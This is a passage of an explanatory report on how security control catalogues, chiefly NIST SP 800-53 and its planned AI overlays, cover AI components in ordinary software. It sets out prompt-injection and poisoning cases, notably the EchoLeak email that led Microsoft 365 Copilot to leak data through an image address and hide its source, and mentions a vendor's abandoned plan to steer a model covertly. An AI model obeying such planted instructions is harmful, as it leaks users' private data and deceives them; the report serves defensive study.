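# Security frameworks and classification schemes for AI components in conventional software

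## What is an AI component, and how does it get into ordinary software?

An AI component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the prompts, data stores and settings that shape that behaviour. Examples include the spam filter in a mail program, the button in a document editor that summarises a contract, and the software agent that rebooks a cancelled flight on a travel site. Unlike the rules of conventional software, which programmers write as code, a trained model's rules come from data, so nobody can tell from the source code how the component will treat a particular input.

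A component's AI capability is what it does for the software around it, such as scoring, generating text or taking actions. This matters to a security team at least as much as the model does, because the same language model can summarise contracts in one product and delete files in another, and its failures would have very different consequences in each. Embedded AI is an AI component inside a product whose main purpose is something else, so the term covers the chat window in a banking app but not a public chatbot. Most security rules for software predate the spread of such features, and some rest on assumptions that don't hold for trained models.

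The distinction between an AI component and the system around it comes from software engineering. In *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021) reviewed 248 studies published between January 2010 and March 2020. They proposed the term "AI component" for any part of a system that uses AI to some extent, and "AI-based system" for any system with at least one such part. They counted 34 terms for the object of study that appeared more than twice, including "ML system" (for machine learning) 40 times, "ML components" 19 times, "AI-based system" nine times and "AI components" four times. Most of the terms were not defined, and even the two that researchers defined most often, "deep learning system" and "ML system", were explicitly defined only five times each.

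That survey is of limited use for embedded AI. In most of the studies AI dominated the whole system, and more than a quarter concerned cars, so software like a mail program with a spam filter is barely represented. The search also ended before language models became common in products, so the proportions have probably changed. The phrase "uses AI to some extent" also leaves unclear whether a prompt or a folder of reference documents is part of the component. For security purposes both must be included, because an attacker who changes either one changes what the component does.

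Security documents commonly distinguish three kinds of AI component. A predictive component uses past data to estimate an outcome or assign a class, as when a bank scores a loan application. A generative component produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. An agentic component chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with limited human supervision. These descriptions condense the ones in *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security standards bind federal agencies. The kinds overlap in practice, since most current agents contain a generative model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how these agents run in a loop in which the software acts on the model's output, feeds the result back into the model's input, and repeats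 until the task is done.

### A ticketing program with three AI features

A customer-support ticketing program, for example, opens a ticket for each customer message, lets support workers reply and issue refunds, and keeps the history in a database. All of this worked for years without any AI.

The company then added three features. A priority predictor, which the company trained on past tickets and the priorities workers had given them, scores each new ticket for urgency and orders the queue. A reply drafter sends the customer's email to a language model hosted by an outside vendor and shows the draft to a support worker, who edits and sends it. An agent reads the ticket and the order record and can refund up to $200 without an employee's prior approval. The product is still a ticketing program, and the company budgets for it as one.

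### The parts of an AI component

Someone can change each part of a component while leaving the others alone. Not every component has all six.

| Part | What it is | How it changes on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that turn an input into an output | Somebody retrains the model or swaps in another |
| Prompt | Standing instructions that the program puts ahead of each input to a language model | Somebody edits a text file or a settings page |
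| Retrieved documents | Text that the program fetches while running and adds to the model's input | Anyone with write access to the source edits it |
| Tools | Functions that the component can call, such as a search or a payment | An administrator adds a connection or widens a permission |
| Settings | Values such as the score above which a ticket counts as urgent | An administrator moves the value |
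| Surrounding code | Ordinary code that prepares the input and handles the output | The developer releases a new version |

The retrieved documents deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Fetching documents for a model to draw on is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and companies like it because they can update what the model draws on without retraining it. Attackers can exploit the same property, because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Anyone who can edit a help article that the reply drafter consults can therefore influence the drafts without touching the weights or the code. Vassilev and colleagues compare this shared channel to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

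The surrounding code turns the AI component's output into action. A $200 refund limit in the payment code holds whatever the model produces, but if the limit is only in the prompt, the model can still output a larger refund. Designers get little advice on this code. Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, mapped 16 guidelines from the research literature onto a generic eight-part product architecture that included the AI component, the user interface and the business logic. None of the guidelines applied directly to the business logic, the code that decides what the product does. The researchers had expected to find recommendations there on handling AI output safely, and called the gap surprising.

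Four attacks on these parts come up constantly:

- Prompt injection: text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.
- Poisoning: tampering with training or reference data so that a model later misbehaves.
- Evasion: altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves.
- Model extraction: querying a model in order to recover its design or weights.

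Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage, while other researchers also apply the word to documents that a model retrieves later. Vassilev and colleagues divide prompt injection into a direct form, which the user types in, and an indirect form, which an attacker plants in a web page or document that the system will read. They report that an attacker cannot extract an exact copy of a model but can build one that does the same task about as well. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy. The draft has a separate index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

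### Four routes into a product

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, lists the ways a trained model can be put into use, including on-premises deployment, model as a service, software as a service and product integration. The list takes the perspective of the model's developer, whereas a company that runs the finished product is concerned with who can see inside the component and who can change it.

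The oldest route is to ship the model with the code. The developer puts the weights in the installer, and the model runs wherever the product runs. The developer can see and change the weights, settings and code, but usually not the training data if the model came from somebody else, and can therefore ship a poisoned model without knowing it. A customer who holds the files, or an intruder on the customer's machine, can inspect and copy them and, with some skill, alter them. Vassilev and colleagues call the power to alter a model's parameters "model control", and note that whether attackers have it depends partly on whether the weights are released or the model is hosted. Shipping the model also gives the customer stability, because an ordinary shipped model stays the same until somebody installs an update or retrains it.

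A product can instead call a vendor's hosted model, sending the input over the network and getting an output back while the weights stay on the vendor's machines. The product's developer sees and controls the prompt, the retrieved documents and the surrounding code. Only the vendor sees the weights, and it can replace them without any change to the product's code, unless the contract or the chosen version rules that out. One of the guidelines that Schneider and colleagues collected recommends offering AI systems through such an interface, because this keeps the system's developers in control of how others use it. That is sound advice for the vendor, but the company that builds on the model depends on a part it cannot inspect and sends its customers' words to another firm.

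Sometimes a company gets an AI component without deciding to add one. The supplier of software it bought years ago turns on a new feature in an update, and a "summarise" button appears. The customer sees the button and perhaps a release note. The supplier sees the prompt and the code, but it may be using another vendor's model, in which case only that vendor sees the weights. The customer can turn the feature off if the supplier provides a switch, but can change little else. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* notes that third-party tools increasingly incorporate AI, so buyers need to check data use, security requirements and monitoring. Whether the law treats the updated product as an AI product is a separate question.

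In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants identified a need for stronger contract terms on vendor responsibilities and incident notification. The resulting report stresses detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents and third-party dependencies, but a company cannot keep such records for a feature that its supplier never described.

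The last route may leave the product's code unchanged. Somebody gives an agent credentials or connects it to the product's programming interface, so that it can use existing functions such as refunds, password resets or file deletion. The owner of those functions can see each call in the logs, if the product keeps them, and can narrow or withdraw the permissions. Whoever runs the agent can see and change its prompt and list of tools, and the model's supplier controls the weights. Outsiders also have some influence, because the agent reads text they write. A review of the product's source code would not reveal that a model's output can now trigger a function that used to require an employee's click.

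How an AI component gets into software does not determine what it does. NIST's (2026) outline of security guidance for predictive AI describes two uses, predicting equipment failures from sensor data and screening job applicants from their résumés. It covers each use with a model on the organisation's own premises and with one hosted by a third party.

### The vocabulary of security controls

A security control is a safeguard that a rule or policy requires an organisation to put in place. One example is least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the access its job needs. A control catalogue is a numbered list of controls. The standard American example is NIST's SP 800-53, which lists least privilege as AC-6.

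The catalogue is far too long to apply in full to every system, so an organisation rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Each of the three is rated low, moderate or high, and the highest rating becomes the system's impact level. For each level, NIST prescribes a baseline, the subset of the catalogue that a system at that level starts from. AC-6 is in the moderate baseline.

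An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system or use by adding to it or changing it, although NIST's *Overlay Overview* also allows communities of users to write overlays independently of any baseline. NIST is now preparing a series of overlays for AI. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", the term NIST used when it began the project in 2025. The 2026 outline on predictive AI, for example, assumes that the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline, including the control AC-6, and adds guidance to that control that the minimum access rights should cover models and data pipelines as well as users and services.

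A taxonomy is an ordered set of named classes. Vassilev and colleagues give people common names for attacks by sorting them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A classification scheme adds rules for assigning an item to a class and for what follows from that assignment. The impact levels are a simple example because a system's highest rating determines its class, which then determines its baseline.

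The last two terms, weakness and vulnerability, describe flaws. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE list of weaknesses, defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in one product, and gets its own entry in a separate list, CVE. For example, building database queries from unchecked user input is a weakness that thousands of programs have had. If the search box in one release of a web shop's software lets a visitor read the customer table that way, that release has a vulnerability.

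## Which assumptions of ordinary security controls fail for AI components?

Ordinary security controls depend on assumptions about how programs behave. Input validation assumes that software can tell instructions from data, and integrity checks assume that harm requires an unauthorised change. Change control assumes that behaviour changes only when the code does. Patching assumes that a developer can remove a flaw permanently, and testing assumes that software that passes a test will keep passing it. These assumptions mostly hold for conventional code but not for trained models. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, attributes several gaps in current AI security frameworks to their origins in traditional software security. Many conventional controls still work, though sometimes at a different point in the system.

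### Software can tell instructions from data

Input validation means checking what enters a program before acting on it. For example, a date field accepts only dates, and a quantity can't be negative. With free text, the main danger is that the program runs the text as a command, as happens in SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that it is dangerous to see prompt injection as the same problem, as many security people do.

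David C contrasts language models with databases, which handle instructions and data differently. A database engine executes instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query. Developers can therefore fix the root cause of SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the engine never runs that text. A language model has no such separation because it takes the developer's prompt and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of one. In his example, a recruiter's tool asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, but nothing inside the model marks that line as data.

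Developers have tried to add the division afterwards by building detectors for injected text, training models to put the developer's instructions first, and wrapping outside text in tags. David C accepts that some of this makes attacks harder, but says that it imposes a distinction on a technology that doesn't contain one. He is especially wary of filters for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. He concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place for a language model.

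The lack of a built-in boundary doesn't necessarily mean the lack of an adequate one. Training could teach a model to respect a distinction that its design doesn't enforce, and some recent models resist injection very well. But developers have only a measured failure rate for a trained model, whereas they can read a parameterised query and know that the boundary holds for every input.

David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that an outsider induces to misuse its greater authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which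 was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Each component had worked as intended, but the compiler was acting on authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and the customer's token for the debugging output, so the customer could not make it write to a file he had no token for.

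The cure works because the compiler's code records which request came from whom. A language model's output doesn't reliably show which part of the input produced it, which is why David C calls such models "inherently confusable". The surrounding code therefore has to keep each party's authority separate. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges drop to that person's.

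In the ticketing program, the rule would let the refund agent look up only the orders of the customer whose email it is reading. It would also stop the agent from approving refunds on its own, since customers can't approve their own refunds. The company could relax the rule and have ordinary code check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that the refund is under $200. Input validation works on an order number and an amount, so the developer can validate the model's output even when there is no practical way to validate its input.

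The priority predictor has a milder version of the problem. It takes no instructions, so nobody can inject any, but a customer can choose words that raise the urgency score, and the email is still valid.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is an example of a confused deputy in a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats and giving the results to a language model. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but in January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an email.

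Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account of the email. It was long and looked like office paperwork, with sections on onboarding new employees, leave of absence, and other subjects. Covering many subjects made it turn up in more of Copilot's searches than an email about one subject would have. Each heading was followed by the same instructions, which were to take the most sensitive information in the context, build it into a web address, and never refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. The instructions were worded as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot.

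The attack then took effect when an employee asked Copilot a question, perhaps about leave. Copilot fetched the email along with internal documents and put them all in the model's context. Anything in that context could leak, including the chat history and the fetched files. The model's answer contained an image whose address held the stolen text. Browsers load images automatically, so the text was sent out as soon as the answer appeared, without the employee clicking anything.

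Microsoft had put several controls in the way:

| Control | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Stop malicious instructions before they reach the model | The instructions looked like a request to a colleague |
| Link redaction | Remove outside links from answers | The filter missed a variant notation that puts the address on a separate line |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved sites | A Teams service on an approved site would fetch any address it received |
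| Source references | Show the employee where an answer came from | The email told the model not to mention it |

The link filter and the list of approved sites had gaps common in ordinary web security, which a better filter and a shorter list would have closed without any advance in AI. The classifier's weakness is harder to fix because legitimate emails also contain polite requests for information.

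Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match each step of the attack to controls in SP 800-53. They file the mixing of outside email with internal files under AC-6, least privilege, and the outgoing request under SC-7, boundary protection. They judge that a strict policy on image sources, a list of permitted addresses or human approval would each have stopped the automatic leak, but that tagging outside text in the prompt would not have been enough. These are reasoned guesses, since they worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack. Their verdicts also conflict on one defence. In their matrix, a default of internal sources fails to stop the leak, but they write in the text that EchoLeak "fails by design" if email from unknown senders never feeds answers about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since a model can't follow instructions in an email that it never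 receives.

Willison (2025) describes the pattern as combining private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the attack, and a company can remove the first with conventional access rules or the last with outbound filtering. In this case only Microsoft could do so, because according to Ravia no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no exploitation against customers.

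Outbound filtering also has to happen where the request starts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the user's inbox and send the contents to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's systems, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring could have missed it.

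### Harm needs an unauthorised change

An integrity check compares a file with a record of what the file should be, usually a cryptographic fingerprint, and raises an alarm if the two differ. It will catch an intruder who swaps the model weights, but not poisoning through normal training, because the organisation itself retrains the model on schedule with its usual sources of data and approves the result.

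Vassilev and colleagues describe three such cases. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users corrupted it so badly that Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Other attackers submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, causing the service to misclassify that ransomware family. None of the attackers needed to break in, because the systems learned from whatever the public sent.

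The ticketing program's priority predictor is vulnerable to a similar attack. Customers write the tickets and workers assign the priorities, so an attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning. A customer could put the same odd phrase into dozens of authentic urgent tickets, which workers would label correctly, wait for the company to retrain the predictor, and then use the phrase to move later tickets up the queue.

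An attacker who tampers with retrieved documents doesn't have to wait for the model to be retrained. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which one crafted document in a knowledge base was enough to steer a model's answers. If an employee with editing rights adds such a document to the help pages, the access log will record it as an authorised edit.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model, and that some datasets are just lists of links to other people's servers. A fingerprint of such a list doesn't verify the data those servers deliver.

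Still, poisoning is hard to carry out, as Vassilev and colleagues also say, because the attacker needs influence over training. Companies can reduce that influence with ordinary access control over training data and help articles. Crude poisoning lowers accuracy noticeably, and one published method tests each example and leaves out those that make the model worse. Targeted poisoning is much harder to detect because it changes the output for a few chosen inputs without changing average accuracy. Fingerprints remain useful for recording which data went into which model, so that a company can later find the bad examples and go back to an earlier version. Isolation also limits the damage. If the priority score only orders a queue, a poisoned score makes other customers wait longer, but if it also triggers refunds, the company loses money.

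### Behaviour changes only when code changes

Change control requires somebody to review, test and approve a change before it goes live. It depends on every change going through the organisation's own release process, but vendors change hosted models outside that process.

An AI service may use different models to answer different requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes prompts through classifiers that flag subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the service can refuse a flagged prompt or hand it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Software that embeds the model needs code to detect the notice that a person would read on a screen.

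Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had originally planned a less visible safeguard for one narrow class of requests. To avoid helping with frontier model development, the company announced that it would modify prompts and steer the model without telling the user. After heavy criticism, it dropped the plan within 48 hours. Few ticketing programs would have triggered this safeguard, but a customer whose requests did would have had no change to review.

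The organisation's own settings can matter as much as the vendor's decisions. Cisco researchers ran attacks spread over several conversation turns against 15 commercial models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that 88.3% of the attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded with its reasoning mode off, and 43.5% with it on. An administrator who turns reasoning mode off to save time or money could therefore roughly double the attack success rate without changing any code. The researchers found no mention of this effect in the public benchmarks and model documentation they reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

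The developer can extend change control beyond code by reviewing prompts, settings and reference documents in the same way, using a fixed model version where the vendor offers one, and requiring advance notice of changes in the contract. Logging which model answered each request would reveal a substitution if the vendor identifies the model. Running a fixed set of test inputs every week may reveal a substitution that the vendor doesn't report. For a model that ships with the product, the old assumption nearly holds if the settings and reference documents don't change.

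The vendor's power to change things isn't all bad for customers, either. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak reached every organisation without anyone installing an update.

### Developers can patch a flaw and pass a test once

With most conventional flaws, an attack either works against a given version of the software or it doesn't, so a developer can correct the code and rerun the attack to confirm the fix. Attacks on trained models tend to succeed only some of the time, and retraining lowers the success rate, often without bringing it to zero. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) call many AI vulnerabilities only partially patchable.

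Training a model to resist a known attack can reduce the attack's success rate without eliminating it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains against its own models. One trick the attacker discovered fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI trained later models on such attacks, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%. That is a large improvement, but a conventional patch would be considered inadequate if the attack it targeted still sometimes worked.

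Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try again. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries | In 300 tries | In 3,000 tries |
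|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 26% |

The same calculation limits what a clean test can prove. If 300 test attacks all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true attack success rate is below about 1%, because a component with a 1% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A component with a true rate of 0.5% would pass the 300-trial test about 22% of the time, and an attacker with 1,000 tries would then almost certainly succeed.

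Real attempts aren't independent, so repetition helps attackers less than the formula suggests. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the formula would give practically 100% by then. Some attacks presumably kept failing however often the tester repeated them. Repetition is also less useful to testers, since 300 variations on one failed idea reveal little about a new idea. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a long list of findings from a red team (people or programs that attack a system to test it) may be the same attack many times over.

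A test that finds no weaknesses also covers only the kinds of attack the tester thought of. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share of the same set. SC Media reports that in Cisco's study, GPT-5.4 failed to resist 2.7% of single-message attacks and 24.7% of attacks spread over a conversation. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the single-message rate was the higher one, at 64.9% compared with 30.9%, so testers can't estimate the conversation rate by applying a standard correction to the single-message rate.

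Models can resist some prompt injection, and the choice of model affects how much. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attackers got past Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when one safeguard scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. The attack success rate without those safeguards was 3.7%. By the rule of three, zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one random trial. Opus 4.6, which was very vulnerable in the graphical interface,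 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular setting, and a company can't assume that the vendor's figure holds for its own product.

Testing is still worthwhile, but the company has to repeat it whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change, and add each newly discovered attack to the test set. Two older controls can lower an attacker's chance of success by reducing the number of attempts. The first is a limit on attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who gets ten tries instead of 300 has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once instead of 95%. The second is monitoring. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, and failed tool calls may reveal them early.

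The other control limits how much an attacker can gain from each success. If the payment code enforces the $200 limit and an attacker can fool the refund agent once in every hundred tries, 300 tries will cost the company $600 on average.

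## How far do general security control catalogues cover AI components?

Limits on attempts, narrower permissions and outbound filtering are old controls, so a catalogue that already lists them might need little change to cover AI components. NIST takes roughly this view. In *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from a May meeting with security practitioners, its staff wrote that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for any software.

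NIST's own drafts only partly support that view. SP 800-53 has a control for nearly every subject that matters to an AI component, from access rights to data origin. But several of those controls are not in the moderate baseline, and their wording is little help to a security team working with a trained model.

The general wording is intentional. NIST describes its Risk Management Framework, the process by which federal agencies choose, apply and check controls, as technology neutral, so that the same method fits any information system. Neutral wording goes out of date slowly, but it also means AC-06 (the newer way of writing AC-6) applies to a refund agent exactly as it applies to a clerk. The company has to work out what access the agent should have while it reads a stranger's email.

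### How NIST builds an overlay for AI

Overlays let NIST supply the missing detail without rewriting the catalogue. NIST described its method in the January 2026 outline on predictive AI. Its staff first match the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls in SP 800-53. They note which of those controls an organisation should already have as part of the moderate baseline, then tailor the controls to a use case, such as screening job applicants.

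NIST can tailor a control by rewriting the requirement, filling in a value that SP 800-53 leaves open (such as how often to scan), or adding to the discussion, which is the explanatory text beneath the requirement. The difference matters because assessors check an organisation against the requirement and its values, while the discussion only gives advice on how to meet them.

NIST assumes that a moderate baseline and a working security programme are already in place, and that the AI system is of moderate impact. When the overlay includes an enhancement, which is an optional addition to a control numbered in parentheses, NIST assumes that the underlying IT system already has the main control.

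These assumptions suit a federal agency that adds a model to a system it runs. They are less likely to hold for a company whose ticketing program has a low rating, or no rating because no rule required one. NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives to the moderate baseline, and the overlays are optional.

### Five use cases, and where a bought product fits

NIST proposes five use cases for the project, which it renamed from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026. It plans to cover them in four volumes, after a general volume on the method.

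| Use case | Planned volume | Nearest feature in the ticketing program |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | Priority predictor |
| Adapting and using generative AI (assistants and language models) | IR 8605B | Reply drafter |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | None |
| Using a single AI agent | IR 8605D | Refund agent |
| Using several AI agents together | IR 8605D | None |

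The ticketing company would therefore need three overlays for one program, each with controls for one type of AI. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays, but the company would first have to sort its features by type, and a supplier's release note may not give it enough information to do so.

None of the five use cases is about AI inside a product that an organisation buys for another purpose. The agent use case probably comes closest. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's August 2025 concept paper gave the example of an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries, and companies often get such an assistant as part of an office suite. The predictive outline covers models that a third party hosts, but hosting a model is separate from embedding it in a product. A company that rents a hosted model can write all the surrounding code itself, while one that buys a finished product may only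 be able to turn the AI on or off.

The outline's three entries on acquiring systems include vendor-supplied products. NIST assumes in these entries that threat modelling, quality metrics and the reuse of threat information work the same way whether the organisation trains the model or a vendor delivers it inside a product. But a customer whose supplier has just turned on a "summarise" button can't model threats to a design it has never seen. It would need the supplier's analysis, which it may have no contractual right to.

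The volume for developers doesn't obviously help the ticketing company either, because the company writes software around somebody else's language model. NIST describes the volume as linking SP 800-53 to existing advice for developers of generative AI and of dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people could also use to cause serious harm. The volume on "adapting and using" generative AI may cover the company's work, but NIST has not yet published a draft of it.

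### What NIST has published

The schedule has slipped several times. NIST first aimed to release a public draft for one use case in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to between April and June 2026. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) then reported that Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the overlays, expected the predictive draft in summer and the agent draft by early autumn. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the newest overlay document on it.

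The outline covers only predictive AI, so NIST has published no overlay text for generative or agentic components, the two kinds that prompt injection affects most. NIST reports more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security, and its staff will use them for the agent overlay. In November, NIST released a draft successor to the taxonomy that the overlays are based on. The draft focuses on agents, so NIST may have to redo part of the mapping before it finishes the first volume.

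Pillitteri told reporters that NIST would release the volumes one at a time as drafts and improve them along the way, because organisations are already adopting AI. NIST plans to finalise the series in 2027.

### The eleven controls in the January outline

NIST works through 11 controls in the outline and names 48 more that it may include. It presents the 11 as examples of the intended level of detail, so they are better evidence of how NIST expects to adapt a control than of which controls the finished overlay will contain.

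NIST's draft overlay adds to the discussion text of all 11 controls and fills in a value for one of them, RA-05, but it doesn't change any of their requirements. If the final overlay doesn't either, a company could record its servers and software versions under CM-02, leave out the model, and still argue that it had met the requirement. An assessor who disagreed could cite only advisory text. The final version may be firmer, since NIST's template allows changes to requirements, and NIST asked reviewers whether SP 800-53 needs new controls.

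Only five of NIST's 11 examples for the simplest kind of AI component are in the moderate baseline: AC-06, CM-02, CM-04, RA-05 and SI-04(02), which concerns automated monitoring. An organisation that had implemented the whole moderate baseline would still lack the other six, which cover threat modelling, quality metrics, reuse of threat information, detection of denial-of-service attacks, prevention of data exfiltration, and detection of unauthorised commands. The full catalogue covers AI components noticeably better than the baseline, which is where most organisations that use SP 800-53 start.

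Reddy and Gujral filed EchoLeak's outgoing request under SC-07, boundary protection, which is in the moderate baseline. The enhancement that deals specifically with exfiltration, SC-07(10), is not in that baseline. NIST's added text for SC-07(10) concerns another kind of loss, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data or design. NIST suggests testing whether an attacker could plant data that makes such extraction easier. SC-07(10) is the right control for an assistant that puts stolen mail into an image address, but that advice would help little with the problem.

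The entry on quality metrics, SA-15(01), comes closest to dealing with attack success rates. NIST expects organisations to hold back a model until it meets their own metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks. The entry gives no metric or threshold, so the ticketing company would have to set its own limit. If it decides that no more than one attack in a thousand may succeed, it would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to support the claim that the model meets that limit.

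#### CM-02: recording the configuration

CM-02 requires an organisation to keep a current record of a system's approved configuration. NIST notes that the usual record may leave out machine-learning libraries, model architectures and some computing environments. It extends the control to cover these, along with data pipelines and model configuration files.

This advice is good and fairly easy to follow for the priority predictor. The company trained the model, so it can record the architecture, the version of the training data and the score above which a ticket counts as urgent. For the reply drafter, the company can record its own prompt and the name of the hosted model, but not the weights. If the vendor replaces the weights and keeps the name, the record will still look correct even though the model has changed.

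#### CM-04: analysing a change in advance

Under CM-04, an organisation analyses the security and privacy effects of a change before making it. NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it extends the analysis to that behaviour and to the data pipeline. Cisco's finding that Grok 4.1 Fast resisted fewer attacks with its reasoning mode off illustrates this warning, although it concerns a generative model.

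An engineer can often judge the effect of a code change by reading the code, but judging the effect of a new threshold or batch of training data requires running the component before and after the change and comparing the results. NIST's entry for CM-04 doesn't specify such a test. The control also depends on the organisation knowing about the change beforehand, so for a hosted model, advance notice in the contract would help more than any rewording of the control.

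#### RA-05: scanning for vulnerabilities

RA-05 requires regular scans for vulnerabilities, at a frequency that each organisation sets. NIST specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. This is the only one of the 11 entries that would give an assessor something new to check. However, NIST does not define "significant", so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a vendor's model update requires a scan.

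Scanners mostly compare installed software with lists of known vulnerabilities. That works for machine-learning libraries, which NIST notes change often, but it wouldn't reveal a poisoned priority predictor, because no list covers one company's model. Penetration testing, in which testers attack the system as an intruder would, is more likely to detect the poisoning, and it is among the 48 controls that NIST may add.

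#### SI-03(08): detecting unauthorised commands

The outline's most questionable comparison is in its discussion of SI-03(08), where NIST advises organisations to parse incoming data for system-level commands, much as they identify SQL injection. NIST adds that a command that can't run is still worth detecting, because the attacker may use the system's response to refine the next attempt.

The advice is sound for a conventional predictive model. The priority predictor can't follow instructions, so a database command in a ticket endangers the ordinary code around the model, and ordinary detection methods apply.

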